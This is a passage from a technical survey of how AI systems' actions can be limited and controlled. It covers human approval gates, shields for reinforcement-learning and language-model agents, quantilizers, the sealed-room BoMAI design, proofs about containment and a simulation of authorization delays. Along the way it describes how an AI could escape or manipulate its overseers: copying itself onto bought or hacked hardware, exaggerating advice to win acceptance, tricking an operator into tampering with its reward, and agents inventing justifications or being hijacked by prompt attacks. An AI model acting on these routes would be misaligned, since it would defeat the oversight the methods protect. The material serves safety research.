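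For systems that give advice, Drexler also proposed that developers score each recommendation by the results the client would get if the client accepted it. Suppose an adviser can recommend plan A, which would gain the client 10 units and which the client has a 90% chance of accepting, or plan B, which would gain 15 but has only a 40% chance. If developers score the adviser on the results it actually produces, it recommends A, because 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.4 × 15 = 6. It can also raise its score by exaggerating A's benefits, since that makes the client more likely to accept. Under Drexler's proposal, it recommends B, and it gains nothing by manipulating the client because the chance of acceptance doesn't affect its score.

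Even so, Drexler expected competition to favor manipulation. If developers succeed by attracting users, the most appealing advice will prevail, just as false news stories often get the most attention. A developer who scores advice honestly may lose customers to one who doesn't, so honest scoring is another limit that developers would have to impose deliberately.

Drexler wrote that narrow services "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling AGI, because they would make AGI easier to build. He expected someone to build it "unless actively prevented", because so many people wanted to. He also doubted that most of the world's AI capability would ever be inside one box, since research and development are spread across many groups. He saw this as an advantage because people could use many comparable systems to check each other. But it also means that a limit adopted by one laboratory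 doesn't bind the others.

### What human review costs as systems get faster

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are better than tools at both acting and learning. The "want" in the title is figurative. The pressure towards agents comes from people, who use Google Maps for directions but really want to get to their destination without having to drive.

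Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. Suppose that human review takes up a fraction h of the time needed for each decision, and the AI's work takes up the rest. If the AI becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If human review takes half of a process's time, doubling the AI's speed makes the process 1.33 times as fast, and making the AI ten times faster makes it 1.82 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would only double the process's speed. Gwern gives the example of a trading program that would be crippled against fully automated rivals if it had to wait for a human overseer.

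Keeping the reviewer also slows the process more, relative to running without one, as the AI gets faster. At first, review takes half the time of each decision, so dropping it would only double the pace. Once the AI is ten times faster, each decision takes 0.55 of the original time with review and 0.05 without it, so dropping it makes the process 11 times as fast. When the AI is 100 times faster, the factor is 101. A developer might adopt such a check unprompted while the AI is slow and makes many mistakes, but the same check can become a deliberate limit if the developer keeps it for years.

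Human review can start to make decisions worse as well as slower. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the work, but players still added a lot by choosing among the suggested moves. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings.

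Chess rewards average performance, though, while an approval gate may be there to prevent a rare disaster. Someone who spoils one good move in 100 is a handicap at chess, but a reviewer who wrongly rejects one payment in 100 could still be worth having if they also stop the one transfer that would bankrupt the company. A developer who measures only average performance would miss that benefit.

Amdahl's law also assumes that every decision waits for a person. Drexler distinguished three roles for people in automated AI research: participating in it, setting its objectives, and monitoring it. Only participation has to cause delays, so he thought people could oversee the work without slowing it down. He restricted this argument to basic research, whose results don't have to affect the outside world directly. A monitor who works alongside a process may object only after an action has happened,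 so this kind of monitoring is not an approval gate.

Drexler accepted that speed would favor direct AI control in areas such as missile defense and financial trading. But he expected senior decision-makers to keep control of strategy, which changes more slowly, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Having people approve whole plans instead of single actions makes h much smaller. If a person spends one hour choosing a plan that takes the AI 99 hours to carry out, the person's share of the time, h, is 1%, and speeding up the AI's work can still make the process almost 100 times faster. But the person no longer sees each action before it happens. Approving plans works only if the danger is visible in the plan, and Carlsmith worried that people might not recognize a dangerous strategy even while watching it.

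### Whether acting also makes a system smarter

Gwern's argument about learning starts from the fact that some data are much more useful than others. Suppose a system has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". It needs roughly 1,000 random examples to locate that point to within 0.001. If it can choose the examples, it can test the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Ten examples are then enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For an error of ε, the number of examples falls from about 1/ε to about log₂(1/ε). Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind and practical cases such as AlphaGo, which reached a professional level by predicting the moves in human games of Go but became superhuman only after it played against itself.

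Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do anything a tool can. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is, which a developer would need to know to decide whether a limit sacrifices too much performance.

How much limiting a system's actions hampers its learning depends on which actions the developer removes. Gwern's definition of actions includes choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing, and which examples to study next. Most of these happen inside the computer, so a developer can allow all of them and still stop the finished system from sending email or spending money. AlphaGo improved through its own moves without affecting anything outside the game. The argument that systems learn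 better by acting is therefore strongest where they can't practice in a simulation, as in dealing with people or running laboratory experiments. Elsewhere, the case against banning outward actions rests mainly on the economic argument.

The same research makes Karnofsky's line between tools and agents less clear. Critics had suggested that a tool's internal planning might develop dangerous aims. Gwern considered this mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. A program may still contain something that resembles an agent even after the instruction to execute is removed.

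Gwern calls the use of AIs as tools a "highly unstable equilibrium", but grants that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. But that doesn't give companies an incentive to remove every limit on agents, since a customer who wants an assistant to book flights may also want it to be unable to empty their bank account.

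### Pre-approved actions in a competitive market

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, considers stricter limits by imagining a modern person arriving in the Stone Age with only their present knowledge. They would know far more than anyone else but probably couldn't take over, because they could be in only one place at a time and would have no fast way to send messages. An AI with internet access wouldn't have these limits. Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, so a superintelligent system with bad goals could buy or hack enough hardware to run thousands of copies of itself.

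Developers could recreate some of the time traveler's limits by running AGIs on secure hardware and allowing only pre-approved actions, such as answering questions. Ngo wrote that this "seems significantly safer" but is less likely in a competitive market. Judging by the trends of 2020, he thought it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AGI assistant on their phone. He doubted whether developers would accept the limit, whereas Armstrong and Carlsmith were mainly concerned with whether a limit could hold.

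Ngo didn't expect companies or governments to coordinate well by default, given their record on global warming. He thought coordination would be easier if AI took decades to surpass people, or if weaker systems misbehaved in ways that would clearly be catastrophic in stronger ones. He also thought developers' attitudes to safety would matter.

Ngo also expected coordination to get harder as more organizations develop AGI. If 20 developers each had a 95% chance of keeping a limit and decided independently, the chance that all 20 would keep it would be about 36%. Their decisions wouldn't be independent, since one developer dropping a limit would put pressure on the others to drop it too, while a shared law could require them all to keep it.

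Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, later asked whether to think of intelligence as belonging to single AIs, groups of AIs, or people and AIs together. Ngo preferred the last option, but he expected AIs to take over more and more of the thinking in any task. If people wanted to stop this at some point, he said, it would have to be "some sort of regulatory or governmental choice". He guessed that developers couldn't build such a limit into the technology.

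Karnofsky, Drexler, Gwern and Ngo disagree about how strongly competition favors agents, but all four allow that people could deliberately counter that pressure through security measures, active prevention or regulation.

### Three standards for solving control

People who disagree about whether a limit solves control may be using different standards. One is that the limit must hold however capable the system becomes. A more modest standard is that it must hold long enough, on systems useful enough, to matter. The limit may also need to be one that developers would keep even if their rivals didn't.

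In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo thinks it more realistic to plan only until AIs are much better than people at safety research than to seek methods that could align arbitrarily intelligent AIs, though he finds the latter tempting. The AIs that are better at safety research could then help to make their successors safe. Drexler's 2015 paper also presents its methods as transitional. They are meant to give researchers more time and perhaps let them apply superintelligent problem-solving to the control problem. A limit meant to be transitional can do what its designer wanted even if it would eventually fail.

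The limits discussed so far do very differently by these standards:

| Limit | Holds at any level of ability? | Holds long enough, on useful enough systems? | Survives competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-only system with a one-bit output | Yes, if the checker and sealed environment work | Only for questions people can state precisely | Unlikely, because the developer discards the proofs |
| Oracle or tool AI | No, because people act on its answers | Perhaps, while people can judge the answers | Doubtful where rivals offer agents |
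| Pre-approved actions on secure hardware | Depends on the actions | Perhaps, if the approved actions are useful enough | Unlikely without coordination |
| A person who approves every action | No, because the person may miss a dangerous one | Perhaps, while the person understands the requests | Mainly where speed matters little |
| Scientist AI as a guard | Only if the guard keeps up with the agent | Perhaps, if its estimates are accurate enough | Unclear, because it adds cost and blocks some actions |
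| Narrow services | No, because people can combine them | Perhaps, for bounded tasks | Where specialized systems are cheaper or better |
| Least privilege | No, because the task may need dangerous permissions | Partly, by reducing the damage from errors | Usually, because it removes only what the task doesn't need |

Restricting a system to outputting proofs is the limit most likely to hold at any level of ability, because it leaves the system almost no choice about what to output. But people pay for AI systems largely because the systems can make choices, such as how to word a contract or design a drug. Competing developers are much more likely to keep least privilege, but it leaves the most dangerous of the useful abilities in place.

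A simple comparison of costs and benefits shows why this happens. Let b be what the developer gains by leaving an action available, c the losses the developer expects from it, and e the harm it is expected to do to everyone else. The developer will remove the action unprompted if b is less than c. But people as a whole would be better off without it whenever b is less than c + e. Unprompted limits therefore miss every action for which

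c < b < c + e

Suppose that letting an agent run any program on a customer's computer earns its developer $10 million a year. Expected losses from accidents are $1 million for the developer and $20 million for outsiders. The developer comes out $9 million ahead, so it keeps the feature, even though the feature does more harm than good overall. Competition wouldn't change this, because a rival would face the same incentive. So limits that developers adopt unprompted can easily survive competition and still not cover hard cases like this one, where most of the harm falls on outsiders.

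Developers would also suffer in a global catastrophe, so c includes some of that risk. But if a developer believes that rivals will build the dangerous system anyway, holding back seems to lose the profit without making anyone much safer. The developer may then keep an action that it would remove if everyone else did too.

A deliberate limit might still last long enough to matter, depending on how much it slows its developer. Suppose the leading developer is 18 months ahead of its rivals and needs 12 months of safety research at full speed before it can safely build the next system. If a limit cuts the pace of research by a quarter, the research takes 16 months and the developer finishes before its rivals catch up. If the limit halves the pace, the research takes 24 months and a rival catches up first. If the rivals accepted the same limit and also worked at half speed, they would need 36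 months to catch up, and the leader could again finish in time.

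## Mathematical results on agents with restricted actions

A limit's value depends on which outcomes it blocks, but whether developers keep it depends partly on what they give up by doing so. In small models, researchers can calculate exactly which outcomes a limit blocks and how much is lost by keeping it. They have also proved that some limits work no matter how capable the agent is, although every proof relies on assumptions about the agent's environment.

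### How many outcomes an agent can still reach

An agent starts on the center square of a five-by-five grid. At each step it can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighboring squares, so it can reach all 25 squares within two steps. If a developer removes the diagonal moves, the agent can reach only 13 squares within two steps. It can still reach every square eventually, because two straight moves can replace one diagonal move. If the developer also removes the move north, the agent can never enter the two rows above its starting square, so it can reach only 15 squares, however many steps it takes.

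| Moves available (plus staying put) | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight directions | 9 squares | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| North, south, east, west | 5 | 13 | 21 | 25 |
| South, east, west | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

The ban on diagonal moves keeps an agent with two or three steps from reaching some squares, but an agent with four steps can reach them all. Someone who tested the agent for only two steps would find 12 squares it couldn't reach, and might wrongly conclude that it never could. Similarly, a limit of $100 per payment stops an agent from emptying a $5,000 account at once, but the agent can still empty it in 50 payments. To prevent that, the developer would also have to limit the total.

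The number of actions a developer removes is also a poor guide to how much the limit restricts outcomes. Banning diagonals removes four of the nine actions, but given enough time the agent can still reach every outcome it could before. Banning north as well removes one of the remaining five actions and puts ten squares permanently out of reach, because no combination of the other moves can replace it.

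In 2005, the researchers Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much an agent can influence its surroundings, which they called empowerment. It is the channel capacity from the agent's actions to the state of the world some number of steps later. In communications engineering, the capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry. Here the agent's actions are the message, and the later state is what arrives at the other end. For n steps, empowerment is

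max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ)

where A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, Sₙ is the state after the last of them, and I is the number of bits of information that the state gives about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose what to do.

Every move on the grid succeeds, so the agent can choose which reachable square to finish on, and its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable squares. Over two steps, this is log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits with all the moves, log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 without diagonals, and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 without diagonals or north. Over four steps, the agent without diagonals has 4.64 bits, the same as the unrestricted agent has over two, while the agent that also lacks north has only log₂ 15 ≈ 3.91.

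When outcomes depend on chance, empowerment can be much lower than the number of reachable states suggests. An agent whose only button sends it to a random square might end up on any of the 25, but its empowerment is zero because it cannot influence which one.

Empowerment gives every state the same weight, which makes it a poor measure of danger. Suppose that one of the 25 squares is a catastrophe. A limit that removes only that square reduces empowerment from 4.64 bits to 4.58, while one that removes 12 harmless squares reduces it to 3.70 bits and leaves the catastrophe reachable. Empowerment is also hard to calculate over long periods. With five actions available at each step, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 steps, so researchers use approximations.

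### What a limit costs the developer

Researchers can calculate the price of a limit with a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for every step. The constrained version also keeps a tally of risk and puts a cap on it:

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

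Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. R(π) is the policy's average reward, C(π) is its average risk, and d is the cap.

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a fast route, with a reward of 10 and a risk of 1, or a slow route, with a reward of 6 and a risk of 0. If it takes the fast route on a fraction p of its trips, its average reward is 6 + 4p and its average risk is p. Without a cap on average risk, it would always take the fast route and earn 10. With a cap of 0.25, it does best by taking the fast route on a quarter of its trips, which earns an average of 7.

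A standard way to solve such a problem is to charge the agent for risk at a price λ (lambda) and have it maximize

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The right penalty here is λ = 4. The fast route is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, the same as the slow one, so the robot gains nothing by exceeding the cap. λ also measures how much the developer would gain by loosening the cap slightly. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.26 would increase the average reward by 0.04, from 7 to 7.04, which is four times the change in the cap. If the cap is 1 or more, the robot can take the fast route every time, so the cap has no effect and λ = 0.

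λ measures how much reward the developer gives up for each unit of risk avoided. If the reward includes everything the developer cares about, a cap with a positive λ is a deliberate limit, while a developer might adopt a cap with a λ of zero without being asked.

But λ does not measure whether the robot can still reach a harmful outcome. With the cap at 0.25, the developer makes a substantial sacrifice, and the robot still takes the dangerous route on a quarter of its trips. If it chooses randomly and independently each time, it has a 94% chance of taking that route at least once in ten trips.

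A limit with a λ of zero can also prevent a disaster. Suppose the robot could ram a gas pipe, for a reward of 0. Banning this wouldn't lower the reward the developer gets, because a robot that maximizes the intended reward would never do it. But if training had given the robot some other goal, the ban might be all that prevents an explosion. λ doesn't measure this benefit, because it is calculated for a robot that maximizes the intended reward.

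### Shielding

A cap on average risk allows the risky action some of the time, whereas shielding blocks every action that could lead to a violation, while the violation can still be avoided. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) explain the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* using a controller that learns to run a hot-water tank efficiently by opening and closing a valve.

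The developer first writes a specification of what must never happen. In this example, the 100-liter tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, to reduce wear. The developer writes these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing.

The developer then builds an abstract model of what the tank might do. Water flows out at 0 to 1 liter per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 liters per second while the valve is open. The model can leave out the heater's energy use, which is what the controller has to learn, because the safety rules don't depend on it.

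A program combines the specification and the model into a game between the controller and its environment, in which the environment may do anything the model allows. The program then computes the safe set, which contains every state from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. It can start with all the states that break no rule and repeatedly remove any from which the environment could force the controller out of the remaining set. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

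The shield then allows an action only if that action is certain to keep the tank in the safe set. At 94 liters, for example, it blocks the controller from opening the valve. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and if water flowed in at 2 liters per second and none flowed out, the tank would reach 100 liters. The shield can either give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the controller's choice if it is unsafe.

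The guarantee applies from the start of training and doesn't depend on how the controller learns or how capable it becomes. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then produce a violation. The developer can therefore make the shield block fewer safe actions by making the model more precise. But the developer can't safely remove the shield after training, because a controller that has always had its unsafe choices replaced may never have learned to avoid them.

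The guarantee assumes that the model includes everything the real tank can do. If the real pipe delivered 3 liters per second, opening the valve at 93 liters could bring the level to 102. The proof doesn't cover this case, because any behavior outside the model counts as a win for the controller in the game. The specification also has to include everything that matters. The rules about the tank don't mention temperature, so the shield wouldn't prevent the water from scalding someone. A more intelligent controller can't get around the shield if the valve is its only means of acting. If it could also send messages, the model would have to cover how people might respond.

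### Shields for language-model agents

Unlike a tank's valve, which can only open or close, a language-model agent writes tool calls with open-ended arguments and often has to follow rules that companies wrote for people. Since 2025, several groups have adapted methods like shielding to such agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which lets developers state rules about the order of an agent's actions. Agent-C translates the rules into logic and restricts the text the model can generate so that its tool calls comply. It achieved 100% compliance on several benchmarks.

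In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) keep the game from the original method. In their example, a manual for booking business trips requires the agent to check the distance before booking anything and forbids flights for journeys of less than 500 kilometers. It allows business class only if there is an urgent reason to travel and no economy seat is left. Unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything. MENTOR blocks calls that would break the rules immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and suggests calls that would make progress. It also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished while a booking is outstanding.

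The weak point is the translation from the manual into logic. MENTOR uses one language model to write the formal rules and another to write test cases, and both models revise until the rules and test cases agree. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement doesn't prove that the rules capture every requirement. While the agent is running, another language model interprets the task and any tool results written in ordinary language. If that model misread an email as evidence of an urgent reason, the logic would permit the wrong ticket even though it applied the rules correctly.

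*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) relies less on such interpretation. LeanGuard checks each tool call against a policy written in the proof language Lean. It allows a call only if some rule permits it, the call meets every requirement, no rule forbids it, and the check runs without an error. It takes the facts it checks from the company's own database and a record of earlier events, so an agent can't satisfy the policy by writing that the customer has agreed.

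Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's checker never allows a call that the policy denies. If the checker's information about the world is accurate and every call that matters goes through it, no agent can make a forbidden change, however capable it is. Unlike the tank's shield, LeanGuard doesn't calculate which future states remain safe. It doesn't need to, partly because refusing a call usually changes nothing, whereas a car heading for a cliff will go over the edge unless it brakes or turns.

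Five small open models performed simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company, with and without LeanGuard. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it. Average task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also explained why. Because these drops are small, some developers might adopt LeanGuard without being required to.

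Legitimate work suffered much more in a second test, in which attackers tried to hijack the agents. LeanGuard let the agents read information but not change anything. The success rate of attacks made directly through the user's instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Only the phone company's agents did their legitimate work as well as before, because none of it required changing anything.

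In the customer-service test, an AI judge rated 5.6% of episodes with LeanGuard as breaking the company's original written policy, compared with 9.7% without it. The judge isn't fully reliable, but some of the remaining violations probably come from requirements that the Lean policy left out. LeanGuard also blocks general shell commands because it can't determine what they will do. This preserves the guarantee but removes one of the most useful tools an agent can have.

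### Quantilizers

A shield works only if someone can specify what must not happen. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called the quantilizer that needs no such specification. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead looks for good actions among those that people might plausibly take.

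A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, which gives the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks from these at random in proportion to their probabilities in D. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore picks from the best 10% of what people would do. If q is 1, the system imitates people. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always choosing the best action that any person might take.

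Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this safer. A quantilizer takes any action a with probability

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If one person in a million would do something that crashes the market, a 0.1-quantilizer does it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. The same factor applies to damage that the system's goal leaves out. If people's actions cause an average of $5 of such damage, a 0.1-quantilizer's actions cause at most $50 on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer's at most $500.

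A simpler procedure shows why the bound doesn't depend on the system's ability. Suppose that ten people each write a plan without the system's influence, and the system picks one. The chosen plan can't do more harm than all ten combined, so on average it does at most ten times the harm of a single plan written this way. This is true even if the system is far more intelligent than people and deliberately picks the most harmful plan. Software could restrict the system to this choice by accepting only a number from 1 to 10 from it.

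But the bound gets weaker as the system becomes more useful. To find a plan as good as the best in a million human plans, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million, and the bound then allows a million times the usual harm. A quantilizer also can't use an idea that no person would have. Even a modest multiple may be too much if the baseline is bad. If one human plan in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe, a system that picked the worst of ten would cause one about 1% of the time.

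Repeated choices weaken the bound too, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each step of a plan separately, the factor of ten can apply at every step, so it could be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as a person to choose a given ten-step plan. Choosing the whole plan at once keeps the factor at ten, but the system can't revise its choice after each step.

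Carey shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how good the hidden effects, those the system's goal leaves out, can be. The guarantee gets weaker as that limit rises. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, which looks safe, but a 0.5-quantilizer might keep only the harmful half. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

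Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading goals. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so a system that maximized the score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers at the intended task in all three cases. They did substantially better than imitation only at hopping, and only with a q of 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks.

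Nobody has an established way to turn a large AI system into a quantilizer. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, called training a quantilizer an open problem. Training alone would also not enforce the bound.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a system that could come up with ideas no person would have. Like an oracle, it communicates only in text, but it is also designed to have no reason to manipulate the reader.

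BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The work is divided into episodes, and BoMAI tries to maximize only its reward for the current one. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends at once, and BoMAI gets zero reward for the remaining steps.

Even if BoMAI could persuade the operator to go out and seize power on its behalf, that power would be useless to it. The operator would have to open the door first, and by then BoMAI would already have received all the reward it was trying to maximize. Unlike a shield, this setup leaves harmful outcomes reachable, because the operator can still carry ideas out of the room. The room and the short-term goal together ensure that BoMAI gains nothing by seeking those outcomes.

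The argument has a gap, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work. It might infer that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory finally contains, instead of the number the operator enters. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both theories fit the evidence equally well. But under the first theory, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory.

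Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favor theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a theory that needs three extra units starts with a thousandth of the weight. A theory in which rewards depend on events outside the room has to model those events as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

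They call a theory benign if, under that theory, rewards don't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the current episode. They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on benign theories approaches 1. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions during some early episodes. They expect it to do far better than the mentor and argue that it would remain unambitious even if it became omniscient.

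The safety theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence of this in ten simple simulated environments and found that successful agents tended to use larger networks in larger environments. A system for the smallest environment used 20 units in its widest layer, and one for the largest used 1,600. They describe this evidence as preliminary, and it doesn't show that every sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

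They also assume that the true description of the world is among the theories BoMAI considers. To guarantee this, BoMAI would have to consider an enormous number of theories, including a simulation of the entire world, so nobody could run it. The theorem also doesn't establish how many episodes BoMAI needs before it becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but they haven't proved this.

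To make the physical assumptions true, they designed a room in which the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between each layer and the next. A metal cage blocks radio signals, and the operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure between the layers rises unexpectedly, the design calls for erasing the computer's memory and blowing up the room with the operator inside. They describe the room as "well within the budget of a nation or a large company".

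No developer would adopt this limit unprompted. BoMAI can't search the web, run experiments or serve customers outside, and the operator has to judge its work before leaving. If it proposed a drug, its reward would depend on whether the proposal convinced the operator, not on whether the drug later cured anyone, so BoMAI would have a reason to give convincing answers that are wrong. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people could find the error afterwards and return with better questions. But the developer would have to work by slow trial and error while rivals trained their agents on real results.

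### Whether anyone can prove containment impossible

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no containment method can work in general. The paper defines a system as containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it would harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy must decide whether any given program will cause harm on any input.

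The proof uses the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any harmless program T and input I, one could write a new program that runs T on I and then harms people if T stops. The new program is harmful exactly if T stops, so checking it for harm would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no perfect checker exists.

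The proof is valid, but it rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the same point, though it is pessimistic about confining AI. A developer doesn't need to judge every program and can build one whose behavior is easy to check. For example, if a program has to stop after a million steps, running it in isolation will show whether it finishes its task in time.

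Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but say that this won't help with superintelligence. A superintelligent system could run any program and would take in the state of the whole world, and they think it would need this freedom to help with problems like epidemics and poverty. This argument is about usefulness and doesn't follow from the halting problem. It implies that provable containment would make the system less useful, possibly much less useful.

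Their definition also requires the strategy to permit everything harmless, but a gate can be safe without meeting that requirement, as long as its only mistakes are blocking harmless actions. For example, a gate that blocks every action contains any program, and nobody has to predict what the program would have done. LeanGuard applies a less extreme version of this principle when it refuses shell commands because it can't model their effects.

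In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) reaches a similar conclusion using a more general model of agents. He proves that no automated procedure can determine, for every agent, whether it will always follow a given set of rules. But people can still prove that a particular agent will, and he gives the simple example of one that never acts. They could also install a "governor", a separate program that checks each proposed action and passes it on only if it conforms to the rules. The governor doesn't have to predict what the agent will do next, and it doesn't need a new proof each time the agent learns something. Jilk thinks the governor would be fairly easy to build and verify if a computer can decide whether each action conforms.

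That condition fails if the agent can create other agents. To approve a new agent, the governor would have to determine whether it would always follow the rules, which is the general problem that nobody can solve. The developer could forbid the agent from creating successors, or require each one to have the same governor. But Jilk isn't sure that a program could always tell whether an agent had installed the governor properly. The same difficulty arises with any agent that can write and run its own programs, as many coding agents can.

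Jilk also warns that a governor checks actions rather than their consequences, which are what people care about. Software can confirm that a payment is below $100 and goes to an approved supplier, but no proof about the software can establish what the supplier will do with the money.

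## Simulations and experiments with restricted agents

A proof shows what a limit achieves if its assumptions hold, but it usually doesn't show how long the limit delays a bad outcome or how much useful work it prevents. Researchers have tried to measure both, using simulated agents that need permission for some steps and working language-model agents whose tool calls pass through outside software.

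### A model of intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues for restricting what AI systems can do and know instead of only how intelligent they are. Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer, and much of the argument depends on how slowly physical experiments produce knowledge.

The model gives a system scores between 0 and 1 for intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C). Control is the set of actions that the system has permission to take and is able to carry out, much like an action space. The system's impact on the world is then

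IKC + KC + C

IKC covers discoveries that the system makes and acts on. KC covers known procedures, which a system can follow without much intelligence. C covers what a system can do through authority alone, as when a ruler of ordinary ability inherits an autocratic state.

If all three scores are 1, the total is 3. Reducing intelligence to zero leaves 2, reducing knowledge to zero leaves 1, and reducing control to zero leaves 0. This ranking comes from how Luuk wrote the formula, with control (C) in every term. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law, so it can't be evidence that control matters most.

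Luuk uses the model to examine "fast takeoff", in which a superintelligent system gains catastrophic power within minutes to weeks. The system would need to have enough knowledge or get it quickly, turn it quickly into control of something decisive, and then misuse that control. Luuk thinks slow experiments often prevent the system from getting the knowledge quickly, and required authorizations can prevent it from gaining control.

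### How the simulation works

The simulated agent looks for improvements to a system with 100 on-off settings. Each setting represents a hypothesis, which the agent tests by flipping the setting. If the system's overall score rises, the agent keeps the change; otherwise, the time spent on the test is wasted. The effect of each setting depends on several others, and the agent can't test some hypotheses until it has confirmed others. Most scenarios also include decoys, which never raise the score.

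In this model, intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. The agent tests the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. Luuk compared five levels: 0.0009, 0.009, 0.1 (an ordinary agent), 0.9 (a superintelligent one) and 1.

Suppose that a fraction r of the available hypotheses would raise the score. The agent succeeds with probability β by choosing well, and when it picks at random, it still succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

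π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

On average it needs 1/π(β) tests for each success, so the more intelligent of two agents is faster by a factor of

M = π(β_high) / π(β_low)

If half the hypotheses are good, the superintelligent agent succeeds on 95% of its tests and the ordinary one on 55%, an advantage of 1.7 times. If only one in 100 is good, they succeed on 90.1% and 10.9%, and the advantage is 8.3 times. As the share of good hypotheses (r) approaches zero, the advantage (M) approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9, and it can't exceed that however hard the problem is.

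This ceiling depends on the numbers that Luuk assigned. Giving an ordinary agent a β of 0.009 would raise the ceiling to 100, and the simulation doesn't establish which value describes human researchers.

Luuk ran each of the five agents 100 times in each of six scenarios, or 3,000 runs in all, and measured how long they took to make every improvement they could find. In two scenarios, one digital and one physical, the agents needed authorization to test ten hypotheses that led to many others. This made each of those tests take 20 times as long in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one.

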